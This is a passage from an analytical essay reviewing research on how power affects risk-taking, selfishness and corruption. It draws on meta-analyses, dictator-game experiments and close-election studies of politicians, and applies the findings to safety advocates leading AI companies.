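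A second meta-analysis gives a less comfortable picture for the theory. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 154 papers from 2003 to 2023, 63 of them in Chinese and 91 in English. They separated objective power, such as a manager's rank or a chief executive's authority, from subjective power, which is how powerful a person feels. They counted recall tasks and laboratory role-plays as subjective power. These were the average correlations, after a correction for imprecise measurement:

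| | Approach behaviour | Inhibited behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Objective power | 0.09 (39 samples) | 0.09 (5 samples) |
| Subjective power | 0.23 (154 samples) | −0.16 (63 samples) |

These numbers are modest. If scores follow a bell curve and you pick two people at random, the one who feels more powerful will also score higher on approach behaviour about 57 per cent of the time. The one with more objective power will score higher about 53 per cent of the time. If there were no link, both figures would be 50 per cent.

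The results also varied widely around these averages. Across all the studies of approach behaviour, Wei and Jiao estimated that the true correlation lay between −0.14 and 0.51 in 80 per cent of settings, which implies that more powerful people were less bold in roughly a fifth of settings. Some of this variation probably comes from the breadth of the category. Wei and Jiao had four psychology researchers sort 61 behaviours, and approach behaviour included innovation and speaking up at work as well as lying, aggression and corruption.

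One result contradicts the theory. People with more objective (formal) power were slightly more inhibited, but the theory predicts that they would be less so. Wei and Jiao suggest that some office-holders do not realise how much power they have and behave as if they had little. Another possibility is that senior posts bring duties and scrutiny that make people careful. Their definition of inhibited behaviour also included helping and altruism, as well as silence and withdrawal, so senior people might have scored higher because they helped more.

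However, this result is based on only five samples, and it fails one of Wei and Jiao's own checks for publication bias. The check estimates how many unseen studies with no effect would make the result statistically insignificant. The estimate was 15, below the customary safe number of 35 for five samples, so the result is weak evidence against the theory.

The difference between the two rows for approach behaviour is much more secure. Office and the feeling of power had a correlation of 0.42, so plenty of people in high positions did not feel powerful. Wei and Jiao found that feeling powerful accounted for nearly all of the connection between office and boldness. Office may embolden the people who notice their power, or confident people may say they are influential and then act confidently, whatever job they have. Surveys cannot show which explanation is right. If the first is, someone who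 runs an influential organisation but thinks of it as an underdog among larger rivals should show less of this kind of boldness than her position alone would suggest.

Wei and Jiao found that the link between feeling powerful and approach behaviour was stronger in countries where people accept large inequalities of power. China scores 80 on the index they used and the United States 40, and their estimate implies that the correlation is about 0.16 higher in China. They attribute the difference partly to weaker supervision of powerful people in such societies. If they are right, the people who supervise a leader affect how far power emboldens her.

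### A choice about 6,000 jobs

Anderson, one of the theory's originators, worked with Galinsky on the best-known experiments about power and risk, the five studies in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006). In the first two, people who generally felt powerful were more optimistic about risks, and so were people whom the researchers had put into a powerful frame of mind. In another, a powerful frame of mind made people more inclined to have unprotected sex. In face-to-face negotiations, people who felt more powerful took the risk of revealing more about their interests.

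The remaining study used a choice that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had made famous. Khishignyam, Bumdari and Badamdash (2022), in *Power, Optimism and Risk-taking in the case of Mongolia*, later adapted it, and their version shows how it works. Participants first built sentences out of supplied words. For the high-power group, half the sentences contained words such as "authority" and "lead", which were meant to bring power to mind without anyone noticing. Participants then imagined that they were a vice-president at a construction company in crisis, with three projects and 6,000 jobs about to go. They could choose between two plans:

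- Plan A would certainly save one project and 2,000 jobs.
- Plan B had a one-in-three chance of saving everything and a two-in-three chance of saving nothing.

Plan B also saves 2,000 jobs on average (6,000 × 1/3), so a preference for it shows a taste for risk. Other participants read the same plans described in terms of losses, with the statement that 4,000 jobs would be lost under Plan A. People usually gamble more when thinking about losses. Anderson and Galinsky found that the power words and the wording of the plans independently affected people's preferences.

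Across the studies, powerful people took more risks because they thought there was less danger. Belief in their own ability did not explain the effect, which was weaker among those who felt a sense of responsibility.

Khishignyam and colleagues did not find the same pattern. Among 315 Mongolian students, the power words had no significant effect of their own on how people rated the plans, and in a separate study people who felt more powerful were no more optimistic. These results are weak evidence against the original study, because the researchers tested participants who leaned towards the safe plan separately from those who leaned towards the risky one. They could therefore have missed an effect on which way people leaned, which was the effect in dispute. They also suggest that in Mongolia heavy responsibility and insecure posts may discourage supervisors from taking risks, which would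 fit the original theory's exceptions.

*Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* (Khademi, 2020), the online study of how easily participants guess a hypothesis, also measured appetite for risk in three ways, with a much larger sample of 1,632 people. Power had a small effect when people described how willing they were to take risks, but no significant effect on either of the two measures where their choices affected their pay. The stakes were those of an online study, so a chief executive betting a company might behave differently. But if a few minutes of power only change what people say about risk, experiments that rely on imagined choices will overstate its effect on what people do.

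Related findings have also been difficult to replicate. FORRT's record for *Power Posing*, the claim that standing in an expansive pose makes people feel and act more powerful, lists two failed replications and one mixed one. In one of the failures, the pose did not affect a gambling decision and made people feel less powerful. Joris Lammers and colleagues found that both influence over others and freedom from others' influence make people readier to pursue rewards. In a retest, neither kind of power had this effect compared with a neutral group. *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers' reply, attributes this to a change in the instructions.

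A press release carried by Newswise applied Anderson and Galinsky's findings to heads of state and chief executives, although the participants were students. The laboratory effects are too fragile to support the claim about chief executives without direct evidence from that group.

### What confident chief executives pay

In 1997 the management researchers Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick studied the premiums paid in 106 large takeovers, as Armitage (2026) recounts in *Scientists Have Measured How Power Changes the Brains of Mice*. The premium is the amount a buyer pays above the target company's market price. If a company's shares are worth $10 billion in all and a rival pays $14 billion, the premium is 40 per cent. A buyer who pays it must believe she can make the company worth at least $4 billion more than other investors think it is.

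Buyers paid higher premiums when they had been doing well and when the press had recently praised their chief executive. Premiums were also higher when the chief executive earned far more than the next most senior person, a gap that Hayward and Hambrick took as a sign of self-importance. These links were stronger where the board was badly placed to resist, for instance because the chief executive also chaired it. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and lost more when the premium was higher.

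Success and praise may have made the chief executives overconfident, but the same figures could arise if nobody had changed. Imagine 100 cautious managers who all produce steady, modest growth, and 100 bold ones who each stake their division on a gamble that succeeds one time in five. Afterwards, 20 bold managers have spectacular records and 80 have failed. A board that promotes whoever has the best record will choose from the 20, and journalists will write admiring profiles of them. When they later overpay for a takeover, they are taking risks as they always did, and they were promoted because their earlier gamble happened to succeed.

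Some evidence suggests that people who want high positions are bolder to begin with. *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences* (Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen, 2025) found that people with a strong desire to dominate were more likely to take risks and to expect them to pay off. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues, 2025) replicated an earlier finding that people who care more about status are more overconfident. Incentives could also matter, since running a larger company usually brings higher pay and prestige, and a chief executive whose company's shares are trading at a high price can use them to buy other firms cheaply.

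Economists call this problem endogeneity. It arises when whatever produces the supposed cause may also produce the result. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review for management scholars, treats it as a central difficulty in research on power. Hayward and Hambrick's results show that praised, successful and well-paid chief executives pay more for companies, but not how those executives would have behaved without the praise. The finding about boards is the most useful for anyone designing an institution, because a vigilant board may restrain an overconfident leader whatever the source of her confidence.

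Change and selection can also reinforce each other. Armitage describes two studies of vervet monkeys by Michael Raleigh and Michael McGuire. In the first, dominant males had about twice as much serotonin in their blood as subordinate males, and the researchers concluded that high rank had caused the difference. In the second, they removed the dominant male from each of 12 groups, leaving two males in each, and gave one of the two a drug that raises serotonin activity. The treated male became dominant every time, so serotonin activity also affected which male gained rank.

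In a 2017 experiment, Tingting Zhou and colleagues had pairs of mice meet head-on in a narrow tube, where one must back out. They helped one mouse win by using light to switch on neurons at the front of its brain. Mice with more than six assisted wins kept their new rank without further help, while most of those with fewer than five went back to their old one. This is experimental evidence that repeated winning can change an animal lastingly. However, the experiment tested willingness to push, which is different from estimating the value of a company.

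### Hubris in Downing Street

David Owen, a physician who was Britain's foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979, thinks that high office can produce something close to an illness. In 2009, he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson described what they called hubris syndrome, based on their study of American presidents and British prime ministers over a hundred years. According to Armitage's summary of their account, it develops in leaders who have had overwhelming success and have held power for years with little constraint. One sign is the royal "we", as when Margaret Thatcher told reporters in 1989, "We have become a grandmother." Owen and Davidson concluded that Thatcher and Tony Blair had developed the syndrome in office, and that George W. Bush was the only definite case among American presidents.

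Owen says that power triggers the condition and that it usually fades when power is lost. If he is right, power can make leaders reckless who were sensible when they took office. But recovery after leaving office would not prove this, because an arrogant leader who loses his staff, audience and authority has fewer opportunities to be arrogant. He would seem to improve even if power had only revealed his arrogance.

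The diagnosis is also weak because it depends on judgements about famous people whose careers everyone already knows, and historians tend to judge risk-takers by their results. Bush's 2003 speech under a banner reading "Mission Accomplished" looks like hubris because the war in Iraq went badly afterwards. If the war had gone well, the same speech might have passed for confidence.

The neurologist Peter Garrard looked for evidence that depends less on hindsight. In 2013 he and three co-authors, including Owen, compared the language Thatcher and Blair used in office with that of John Major, who governed between them and did not meet the criteria for the syndrome. Blair used "I" and "me" more often the longer he was prime minister. Thatcher's and Blair's language also became more complex during the periods when observers had recorded hubristic behaviour.

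Comparing Blair with his earlier self is better than comparing him with other people, because a fixed trait such as lifelong self-centredness cannot explain why his use of "I" increased. But other things also changed during those ten years. He grew older, and he had to defend taking his country into a war as his own decision, which would give anyone reason to say "I" more often. With only three prime ministers, researchers cannot average out such differences. They would also need to show that Blair's estimates of risk had become less accurate, because a change in pronouns does not establish a change in judgement.

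Thatcher's case suggests that other people can restrain a leader. In its summary of the study, the Maudsley Philosophy Group, a charity of psychiatrists and philosophers, wrote that her hubris first appeared after victory in the Falklands War in 1982. It then subsided, possibly because of her deputy, William Whitelaw. He resigned in January 1988, and the group saw increasing signs of the syndrome from then on. His departure is weak evidence, since by then Thatcher had also won a third election and been in office for almost nine years. But the case is consistent with Hayward and Hambrick's finding about boards, which comes from a very different setting.

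### Optimism about rare and irreversible harms

Suppose power does make people somewhat more optimistic about danger. In most jobs, experience would correct the error. A shop manager who underestimates theft will find out at the next stocktaking. The head of a company that develops dangerous technology cannot rely on experience to correct her if the harm she needs to avoid is rare and permanent.

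A chief executive might approve twenty launches of new AI systems, believing that each carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe when the true chance is 1 per cent. The probability that all twenty go well is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. If her estimate were correct, it would be about 98 per cent. She will therefore probably have a perfect record even though she is wrong by a factor of ten, and the record hardly helps anyone tell whether she is right. It will still look like success, which Owen, and Hayward and Hambrick, associate with growing confidence.

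A little optimism can also reverse a decision when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a chief executive is considering a launch that would bring a benefit worth 1 unit, while a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500. The launch is worthwhile, on average, only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 500. If the true chance is 1 in 250, the expected loss is 2 units and she should refuse. If she thinks it is 1 in 1,000, she will expect a loss of only half a unit and go ahead. So even if power makes people only slightly bolder on average, it could change a decision this close.

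Boldness can also reduce danger. Approach behaviour includes speaking up and acting on one's priorities, and a timid chief executive might never cancel a profitable product over investors' objections. The same confidence could lead someone to launch a product or to stop one, depending on what she regards as the reward. An advocate who sees safety as the reward may pursue it more vigorously once she has power, but one who has come to see influence as the reward, because it is supposed to lead to safety, may take larger risks to keep it.

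Anderson and Galinsky's finding that responsibility weakens the effect seems to favour safety advocates, who presumably feel more responsible for what could go wrong than most executives do. But if an advocate believes that a careless competitor will build the same system unless she builds it first, delay will seem dangerous too, and her sense of duty may push her to launch. She would then need people who gain nothing from the launch to estimate the danger, and to write down their estimate before she tells them what she hopes it will be.

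## Do good intentions protect? Experiments in which leaders divide real money

A leader who reads people well and judges danger accurately may still use her position to enrich herself. Many people expect good character to prevent this. If they are right, the remedy is to put honest people in charge, and sincere AI safety advocates have little to fear from their own power. Yudkowsky claims that sincerity is no safeguard, which would mean these advocates are at risk too. Researchers can test whether honesty protects against this by measuring people's honesty, giving some of them power at random, and paying everyone according to the leaders' decisions.

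In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with students at a Swiss business school. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the others have to accept. The leaders knew their followers were in the same room, but not which students they were.

### One round of the game

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly chose 162 of 478 students as leaders. Each leader made one decision, with either one follower or three, and with either three options or four. Bendahan and colleagues treated more followers and more options as two kinds of extra power, because they define power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. A leader with three followers and four options faced these choices, in points worth 5.6 cents each:

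| Option | Leader | Each follower | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 790 |
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 840 |
| Selfish | 270 | 170 | 780 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 130 | 760 |

The instructions did not call any option selfish. If a leader, Nora, moves from the default to the last option, she gains 150 points ($8.40). Her three followers lose 60 points ($3.36) each, or 180 in total, so the group ends up 30 points poorer. Moving from the default to an equal split would cost Nora only 56 cents and make the group 50 points richer. In every version of the game, followers lost six points for every five that a leader gained by choosing a selfish option.

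These were the estimated shares of leaders who chose either of the selfish options:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Random assignment rules out selection here, but incentives could explain much of the pattern. With one follower and three options, the selfish choice earned the leader an extra $2.80 and cost the follower $3.36. With three followers, it earned the leader the same amount but cost each follower only $1.12. A leader who refuses to take more from any one person than she gains would reject the first deal and accept the second without any change in her values. The fourth option tripled the possible gain, and a student who would not cheat a classmate for $2.80 might do it for $8.40.

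Bendahan and colleagues acknowledged that extra followers reduced the harm to each one, but replied that real leaders are in the same position, since a politician who raids public funds takes very little from each citizen. This makes the game more realistic, but it doesn't help us distinguish a leader changed by power from an unchanged one who has been offered a better deal.

### What happened to the honest leaders

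The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Seven weeks earlier, they had filled in a personality questionnaire that measured honesty. Just before the game, the researchers asked all the students what a responsible leader should choose. About 81 per cent picked the default, 16 per cent the equal split and 3 per cent the selfish option. The researchers announced these results, so every leader knew what the others expected.

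All the leaders began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them, chosen at random, received two more followers. After five more rounds, the same 72 received a fourth, very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Among those who then gained extra power, 19 per cent avoided the selfish options throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 47 per cent of those who gained no extra power. Extra power made leaders more likely to break their own standard, but more than half of those without it also did so at least once, so much of this behaviour had nothing to do with the extra power.

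Among leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20 per cent at first, 25 per cent with the extra followers and 39 per cent with the extra option. It stayed between 13 and 15 per cent among the others. The rise from 20 to 25 per cent was small enough to be chance. The clear rise came with the extra option, which let leaders gain 150 points instead of 50. This suggests that the larger possible gain mattered more than the number of people under their control. The first experiment supports this interpretation less well, because extra followers had about as much effect as the extra option in that experiment.

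Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but those who gained power became more selfish at about the same rate as other leaders who did. Bendahan and colleagues had expected honesty to weaken the effect of power, but they found no sign of this.

With so few leaders, this result is imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, the effect of power on a leader one standard deviation above average in honesty could be anything from about 30 per cent weaker than average to about 50 per cent stronger. Honesty may therefore give some protection, but probably not immunity. More honest leaders also tended to choose less selfishly at the start, and this was still true at the end. Among all the leaders, the correlation between honesty and selfish choices was −0.30 in the first stage and −0.22 in the last.

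Testosterone did seem to matter, since power increased selfish choices more than twice as fast in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. This finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a study of a large group of young adults, reports no link between testosterone and how much money people shared in a dictator game. But it measured the hormone in hair rather than saliva and did not give some players more power than others, so it does not directly contradict the Swiss result.

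Power might also make people feel entitled to more. Mead (2018) tested whether it increases narcissism, particularly entitlement and the exploitation of others. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the researchers told all 206 participants that they had achieved the best leadership score, but told only half that they would be the boss of a group task. Both groups received the same praise, so it is easier to separate the effect of power from the effect of flattery. The hypothesis resembles Yudkowsky's account of the revolutionary who comes to feel that his labours deserve a reward. But participants were bosses for only a few minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether a sense of entitlement lasts.

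### Evidence that values decide the direction

Other researchers have found that power affects people differently depending on their character. DeCelles and colleagues (2012) studied moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's view of herself. According to Bendahan and colleagues, the 2012 study found that people with a weak moral identity were more likely to act selfishly when given power. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), whose task-dividing experiment Nautilus reported, had found a similar contrast between helpful people and people who keep score in their relationships.

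These results fit disclosure, since power brought out tendencies that people already had. They also led Bendahan and colleagues to expect that honesty would protect the leaders in their experiments. That prediction failed, which does not refute the earlier work, because honesty and moral identity are different traits. But it is a reason to doubt that a good score on a character test will protect someone once real money is at stake.

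Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues (2015), in *Out of Control!?*, examined moral identity in 84 Belgian students. The day before the experiment, the students rated how important it was to them to have qualities such as caring, fairness and honesty, as a measure of their moral identity. In the laboratory, they recalled either having power or lacking it, and some did a task meant to wear down their self-control. Among students who had recalled having power, the task reduced helping mainly in those with a weaker moral identity. A second study, in which colleagues rated employees' helpfulness, found a similar result.

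The laboratory study used small groups and relied on power recall, with all its problems. The questionnaire also distinguished poorly between people. The average score was 6.18 out of 7, and a student one standard deviation below average still scored about 5.6. Nearly everyone claimed that being moral mattered to them, so a board choosing a leader could learn little from hearing a candidate say it.

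In another set of experiments, people with power did not act selfishly. Scholl, Landkammer and Sassenberg (2019, *When those who know do share*) expected people with power to keep useful information from their team. In their first experiment, students believed that they would be either a manager or a worker in a building task, and that the manager would divide lottery tickets. While they waited, they worked on a puzzle that nobody could solve without sharing clues, and chose which of their own clues to pass on.

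The first three experiments, with 435 people, largely supported the prediction. Scholl and colleagues then ran two larger ones with 870 people, and across all five they found little or no evidence that power reduced sharing. Powerful and powerless people both shared more when their goal was to solve the task together. But leaders in these experiments could not take money from anyone by withholding a clue, so they faced a much weaker temptation than the Swiss students did.

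How people think they got their power may also matter. *Redefining power in social psychology* (Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie, 2025) describes research by Gobel and colleagues in Japan and the United States. People's view of their power, as entrusted to them by others or earned by merit, helped predict whether they used it to help or to harm. The paper also describes experiments by Wildschut and Insko in which power made players more competitive, and groups competed harder than individuals whether or not power was equal. An advocate who would be generous on her own may therefore be less generous as part of an organisation with rivals.

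### Helping, with and without an audience

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, on whether a temporary feeling of power changes how much people help, donate, cooperate or forgive. On average, power reduced these behaviors by 0.08 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.11, so the effect was not distinguishable from zero. The effect did not clearly differ between people who recalled having power and people who played a powerful role.

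The average effect was near zero, but the results varied enough to suggest that power has opposite effects in different settings rather than no effect. Zhu and colleagues' estimates imply that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.67. If those effects follow a bell curve, power increased helping in roughly 45 per cent of settings and reduced it in the rest.

Two features of the setting seemed to matter:

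| Setting | Average effect of power on helping | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Others could see the help | 0.75 | 10 |
| Others could not see it | −0.37 (not quite significant) | 13 |
| The appeal stressed benefits to the helper | 0.72 | 11 |
| The appeal stressed benefits to others | −0.07 (not significant) | 6 |

The obvious interpretation is that power makes people care more about their reputation and their own goals, so they help more when helping serves those ends. If so, a powerful person's public generosity is a poor guide to what she does in private, and publishing a leader's decisions might improve them.

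But these comparisons are fragile. The ten results for visible help come from only four papers. Two of those, a thesis and an article, supply the three largest effects, and they list experiments with the same group sizes and proportions of women, so the same experiments may have been counted twice. In about twenty of the 106 results, the listed effect lies outside its confidence interval. In most of these, it looks as if somebody reversed a plus or minus sign in one place but not the other. If only the intervals are wrong, the average stands, but if the effects are wrong, power looks more favourable to helping than Zhu and colleagues concluded.

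Zhu and colleagues could not test moral identity because most of the papers included no measure of it, so their average doesn't show whether altruists respond to power differently from other people. The average does count against the claim that feeling powerful makes people unhelpful. The Swiss results are compatible with that average, because extra power in the Swiss game came with more profitable ways to be selfish, whereas many of the pooled experiments changed only how powerful people felt.

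### Two famous results that carry little weight

Piff and colleagues (2012) reported that people of higher social class behave less ethically. They observed, for example, that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other vehicles. But class is a matter of wealth, education and occupation, and a rich driver has no control over the other people at a junction. The drivers' wealth also wasn't randomly assigned, so even a reliable difference could be due to selection. Later research, covering many studies, found that people with higher incomes and more education are slightly more helpful, with correlations of about 0.06 and 0.07. This isn't a direct retest, because helping is different from obeying rules, but it makes a general link between privilege and selfishness hard to believe.

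In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo's team randomly assigned young men to act as guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Some guards became abusive, and Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days. The experiment became a standard example of power turning ordinary people cruel. But Thibault Le Texier studied the archives for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) and found that the organisers had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners and had pressed a reluctant guard to be tougher. The guards may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, so we can learn little from their cruelty about what power does to people without such coaching.

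### Whether altruists should expect to be exempt

Altruists should expect to be tempted too. In the Swiss game, honest students behaved better than others, but they also became more selfish when power gave them more profitable ways to be selfish. An advocate who has always treated people fairly has shown only how she behaves at the stakes she has faced so far, and the stakes may be thousands of times higher if she takes over an AI company.

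This is different from saying that power would change her values. If power had only revealed character in the Swiss game, selfish students should have become much worse and fair ones should have stayed fair. Before the game, Bendahan and colleagues had measured selfishness by whether students kept all the money when a partner trusted them to return half. The selfish students made more selfish choices from the start, but there was no sign that power affected them more than it affected the others. That counts against the idea that power only reveals character, though the sample was small. Students of different characters moved in the same direction, as we would expect if power changed their values or if they were responding to incentives. Incentives are the simpler explanation because the payoffs changed along with the power.

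Bendahan and colleagues suggested an experiment that could separate the two. Researchers would keep a leader's choices with one follower the same while giving her more followers and options elsewhere. If she began to take more from the first follower, a better offer could not explain it. They could also take the extra power away and see whether she returned to her earlier behaviour. Until someone runs such tests, these games are evidence for limiting what leaders can take for themselves, but not for the belief that a few rounds of power corrupt an honest person's aims.

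The game also leaves out a temptation that altruists may feel more than other people. Nora might plan to give her extra $8.40 to a charity for people who need it far more than her classmates do. She could then choose the very selfish option with a clear conscience, but her followers would lose just as much as if she had kept the money.

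## Politicians who barely won and barely lost: what holding office does

The leaders in the Swiss game had power over a few classmates for 15 decisions. A member of parliament may hold her seat for 18 years, meet people every day who want something from her, and come to depend on it for her living. Nobody assigns such posts at random, but luck largely decides who wins an extremely close election, and researchers have used this to find out what years in office do to people.

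### How the comparison works

Suppose Ruth beats Helen for mayor of a small town by 12 votes out of 20,000. If it had rained harder in one neighbourhood, Helen might have won. We can't learn much about the effect of holding office by comparing only these two, because they differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the office. Across many such pairs, those differences between winners and losers should even out.

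Suppose a researcher in an invented country wants to know whether being mayor makes people richer. She records the average wealth of the two leading candidates in 300 towns, before the election and eight years later. Rich candidates win more often because they can pay for bigger campaigns. Everybody's wealth grows by a quarter over the eight years, and winning adds $30,000.

| | Winners before | Losers before | Winners after | Losers after | Gap after |
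|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 towns | $320,000 | $200,000 | $430,000 | $250,000 | $180,000 |
| The 60 closest contests | $240,000 | $240,000 | $330,000 | $300,000 | $30,000 |

If a researcher compares all the winners with all the losers, she will conclude that office is worth $180,000, six times the true figure. In the closest contests, winners and losers started out equal, so the later gap between them is the effect of winning.

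Few contests are that close, so researchers usually include wider margins. They plot candidates' outcomes against their margins of defeat or victory, with one trend line for losers and another for winners. They then measure the jump between the lines where losing becomes winning, a method called regression discontinuity. They also check for jumps in things that office could not have affected, such as the candidates' schooling. If they find one, the narrow winners and losers probably differed to begin with.

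Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers removes most of the selection problem, because people who crave power should be equally common in both groups. The comparison fails if some candidates can tip a close count through fraud or connections. The result also applies only to competitive seats, where voters and journalists probably watch politicians more closely than in safe ones. Losing may also change what a candidate earns. If Helen goes back to a well-paid law firm after her defeat, the mayor's office will look less profitable than it is.

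A more serious difficulty is that office brings Ruth a salary, useful friends, flattery and opportunities all at once. If she then behaves differently from Helen, office may have changed her, revealed what she was already like, or given her different incentives.

### Returning favours in Zambia

In *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016) addressed this difficulty better than most researchers have. They recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or narrowly lost an earlier election and had them play games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return favours.

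The standard game for this purpose is the trust game. One player receives, say, $10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, so $10 becomes $30, and the second player decides how much, if any, to send back. If she returns a larger share to people who trusted her with more, she is reciprocating. Some people like giving money away regardless, so researchers often also test how a player divides money with someone who has done nothing for her.

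Holding office made the Zambian politicians more reciprocal. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers makes it hard to argue that voters or parties had merely picked people who already returned favours. Incentives are also a weaker explanation here than they would be for a council vote, since the games were separate from government business. Politicians who never return favours soon run out of allies, so office-holders may have learned to return them and then carried the habit into the games.

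That makes this better evidence of change than the recall experiments, in which nobody held any power. It is still one study in one country. A sitting politician may also worry more than a defeated one about looking ungrateful, even in a game. The comparison also does not show whether the habit continues after the politician leaves office.

Whether the change is good depends on whose favours the politician returns. Suppose a village votes solidly for Grace, who has promised it a well, and a builder lends trucks to her campaign. Once elected, she gets the village its well. She also gives the builder the contract for a new road, although another firm had offered to build it for less. The same disposition to return favours led her to keep her promise to the voters and to repay something close to a bribe. Enemark and colleagues point out that vote trading, help for constituents and the corrupt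 exchange of public resources all require reciprocity.

In *When reciprocity becomes back-scratching*, Murray (2015) examined harmful reciprocity, in which a connected few swap favours at everyone else's expense. He describes it as common where officials have a lot of discretion. In a laboratory election, Dalmia, Drazen and Ozbay found that wanting to be re-elected may limit how far a leader favours the voters who put her in office, but does not eliminate the favouritism.

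An advocate who gained influence over AI policy would owe similar debts to her early donors, to colleagues who recommended her and perhaps to a company that lent her staff. She could care about safety as much as ever and still go easy on that company, even if nobody had offered her money.

### What Indian legislators gained

If office changes people for the worse, their wealth may show it. Since 2003, candidates in Indian state elections have had to declare what they and their dependants own and owe, so researchers can track the wealth of anyone who runs twice. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) used these declarations to compare winners with runners-up. The winners' wealth grew 3 to 5 per cent a year faster, and the difference held in close contests.

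Schulz's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Finance and Economics* (2014), includes a fuller version of the work, which follows 570 constituencies where the winner and the runner-up both ran again. The median winner started with about 3.8 million rupees, or $76,000. The estimated gain across all the pairs was an extra 3.4 per cent a year, or roughly 130,000 rupees on that sum. The median legislator's salary was 96,000 rupees a year, plus expenses, so legal pay could account for much of an ordinary member's gain. But Schulz and his co-authors found no sign that winners gained more in states with higher salaries.

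The ministers' gains are harder to explain innocently. Their wealth grew over 12 per cent a year faster than that of other winners, although their salaries were only slightly higher and they faced stricter limits on outside work. Because parties might give ministries to people who are good at making money, Schulz and his co-authors also compared serving ministers with former ministers who had kept their seats but whose party was out of government. The serving ministers' wealth still grew nearly 5 per cent a year faster.

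The close-election estimate also varied by state. It was above 10 per cent a year in Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh, four states with a reputation for corruption, but there was no jump in the other states. Bihar also provided an unusually good test. Nobody could form a government after its February 2005 election, so it voted again in October. Some candidates won in February and lost in October, while others did the reverse, so both groups had shown they could win a seat. The results were similar to those for the four states together.

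Winners gained where they could get at money and where they were less likely to face consequences, but they did not pull ahead in the cleaner states. That pattern fits opportunity better than the idea that office makes people greedy wherever they hold it. The difference between newcomers and sitting members leaves more room for the idea that office changes people. Newcomers gained nothing from winning compared with losing, and may even have lost by it, while the advantage for sitting members was over 12 per cent a year. Perhaps people learn to take money during their first term. But sitting members also have more contacts, and those who lost their seats did badly afterwards, which widened the gap.

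All these figures rely on what politicians chose to declare, so a bribe held in a cousin's name would not appear. The figures also leave out everyone who did not run again. Schulz and his co-authors argue that this makes their estimate too low, because losers whose finances had suffered were the most likely to drop out. The disclosure requirement itself may have driven out some of the worst offenders. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019), in *Financial disclosure and political selection*, found that the share of sitting members who left rose by 13 percentage points once the rules took effect. Those who stayed were more likely to win, which suggests that voters did not mind losing the others.

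Bhavnani, in *Corruption Among India's Politicians*, made a similar comparison for state and national elections and estimated the winners' gain at 4 to 6 per cent a year. He judged that 4 to 9 per cent of winners looked suspect because their wealth had risen by more than they could have earned legitimately. He called his results "arguably modest and statistically fragile."

### British MPs and the firms that hired them

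Politicians can profit from office legally. In October 1989, Nigel Lawson resigned as Britain's chancellor of the exchequer. Four months later, while still a member of parliament (MP), he joined the board of Barclays Bank for £100,000 a year, about four times an MP's pay. The bank's market value rose by nearly £90 million on the afternoon of the announcement.

In *MPs for Sale?*, Eggers and Hainmueller (2009) examined how common such rewards were. They used public records to find the value of the estates of 427 Conservative and Labour politicians who had run for competitive seats between 1950 and 1970 and had since died. Wealth at death is a useful measure because it includes money politicians receive after they retire, when they no longer have to declare it.

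Conservatives who narrowly won left estates worth about £546,000 in 2007 prices, while those who narrowly lost left about £298,000. Winning therefore increased their wealth at death by an estimated 83 per cent, with a confidence interval from 8 to 212 per cent. For Labour politicians, the estimate was a fall of 18 per cent, with an interval from −52 to 31 per cent, which gives no sign that office made them richer.

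The Conservative figure is less certain than it looks. When Eggers and Hainmueller adjusted for the candidates' backgrounds, the interval widened to include zero. That analysis also included races decided by up to 15 percentage points, which few people would call close, and halving that limit made the estimate even less precise. However, comparing winners with losers of similar age, schooling and occupation gave wealth increases of 71 to 155 per cent. Conservative MPs probably gained a good deal from office, but it is much less certain that their wealth nearly doubled.

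Most of the money probably came from companies. In 1983, Conservatives who had won a seat held an average of 0.46 directorships in listed companies, compared with 0.13 for those who had not. Counting private companies as well, Eggers and Hainmueller estimated that winning led to roughly one extra directorship, worth about £25,000 a year. By their rough calculation, the extra directorships would account for a sizeable part of the difference in wealth. The firms wanted political contacts and information, and MPs were allowed to sell them.

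Labour MPs earned the same salary and sat in the same chamber as Conservatives. Their convictions may have held some of them back, since many had come from the trade unions, where people would have seen taking a seat on a company board as betrayal. Eggers and Hainmueller put more weight on the unions' control. Unions supplied most of Labour's money and helped choose its candidates, and an MP who defied the union that sponsored him could lose its support and often his seat. Conservatives drew their money from many donors, none of whom could stop an MP from working for somebody else.

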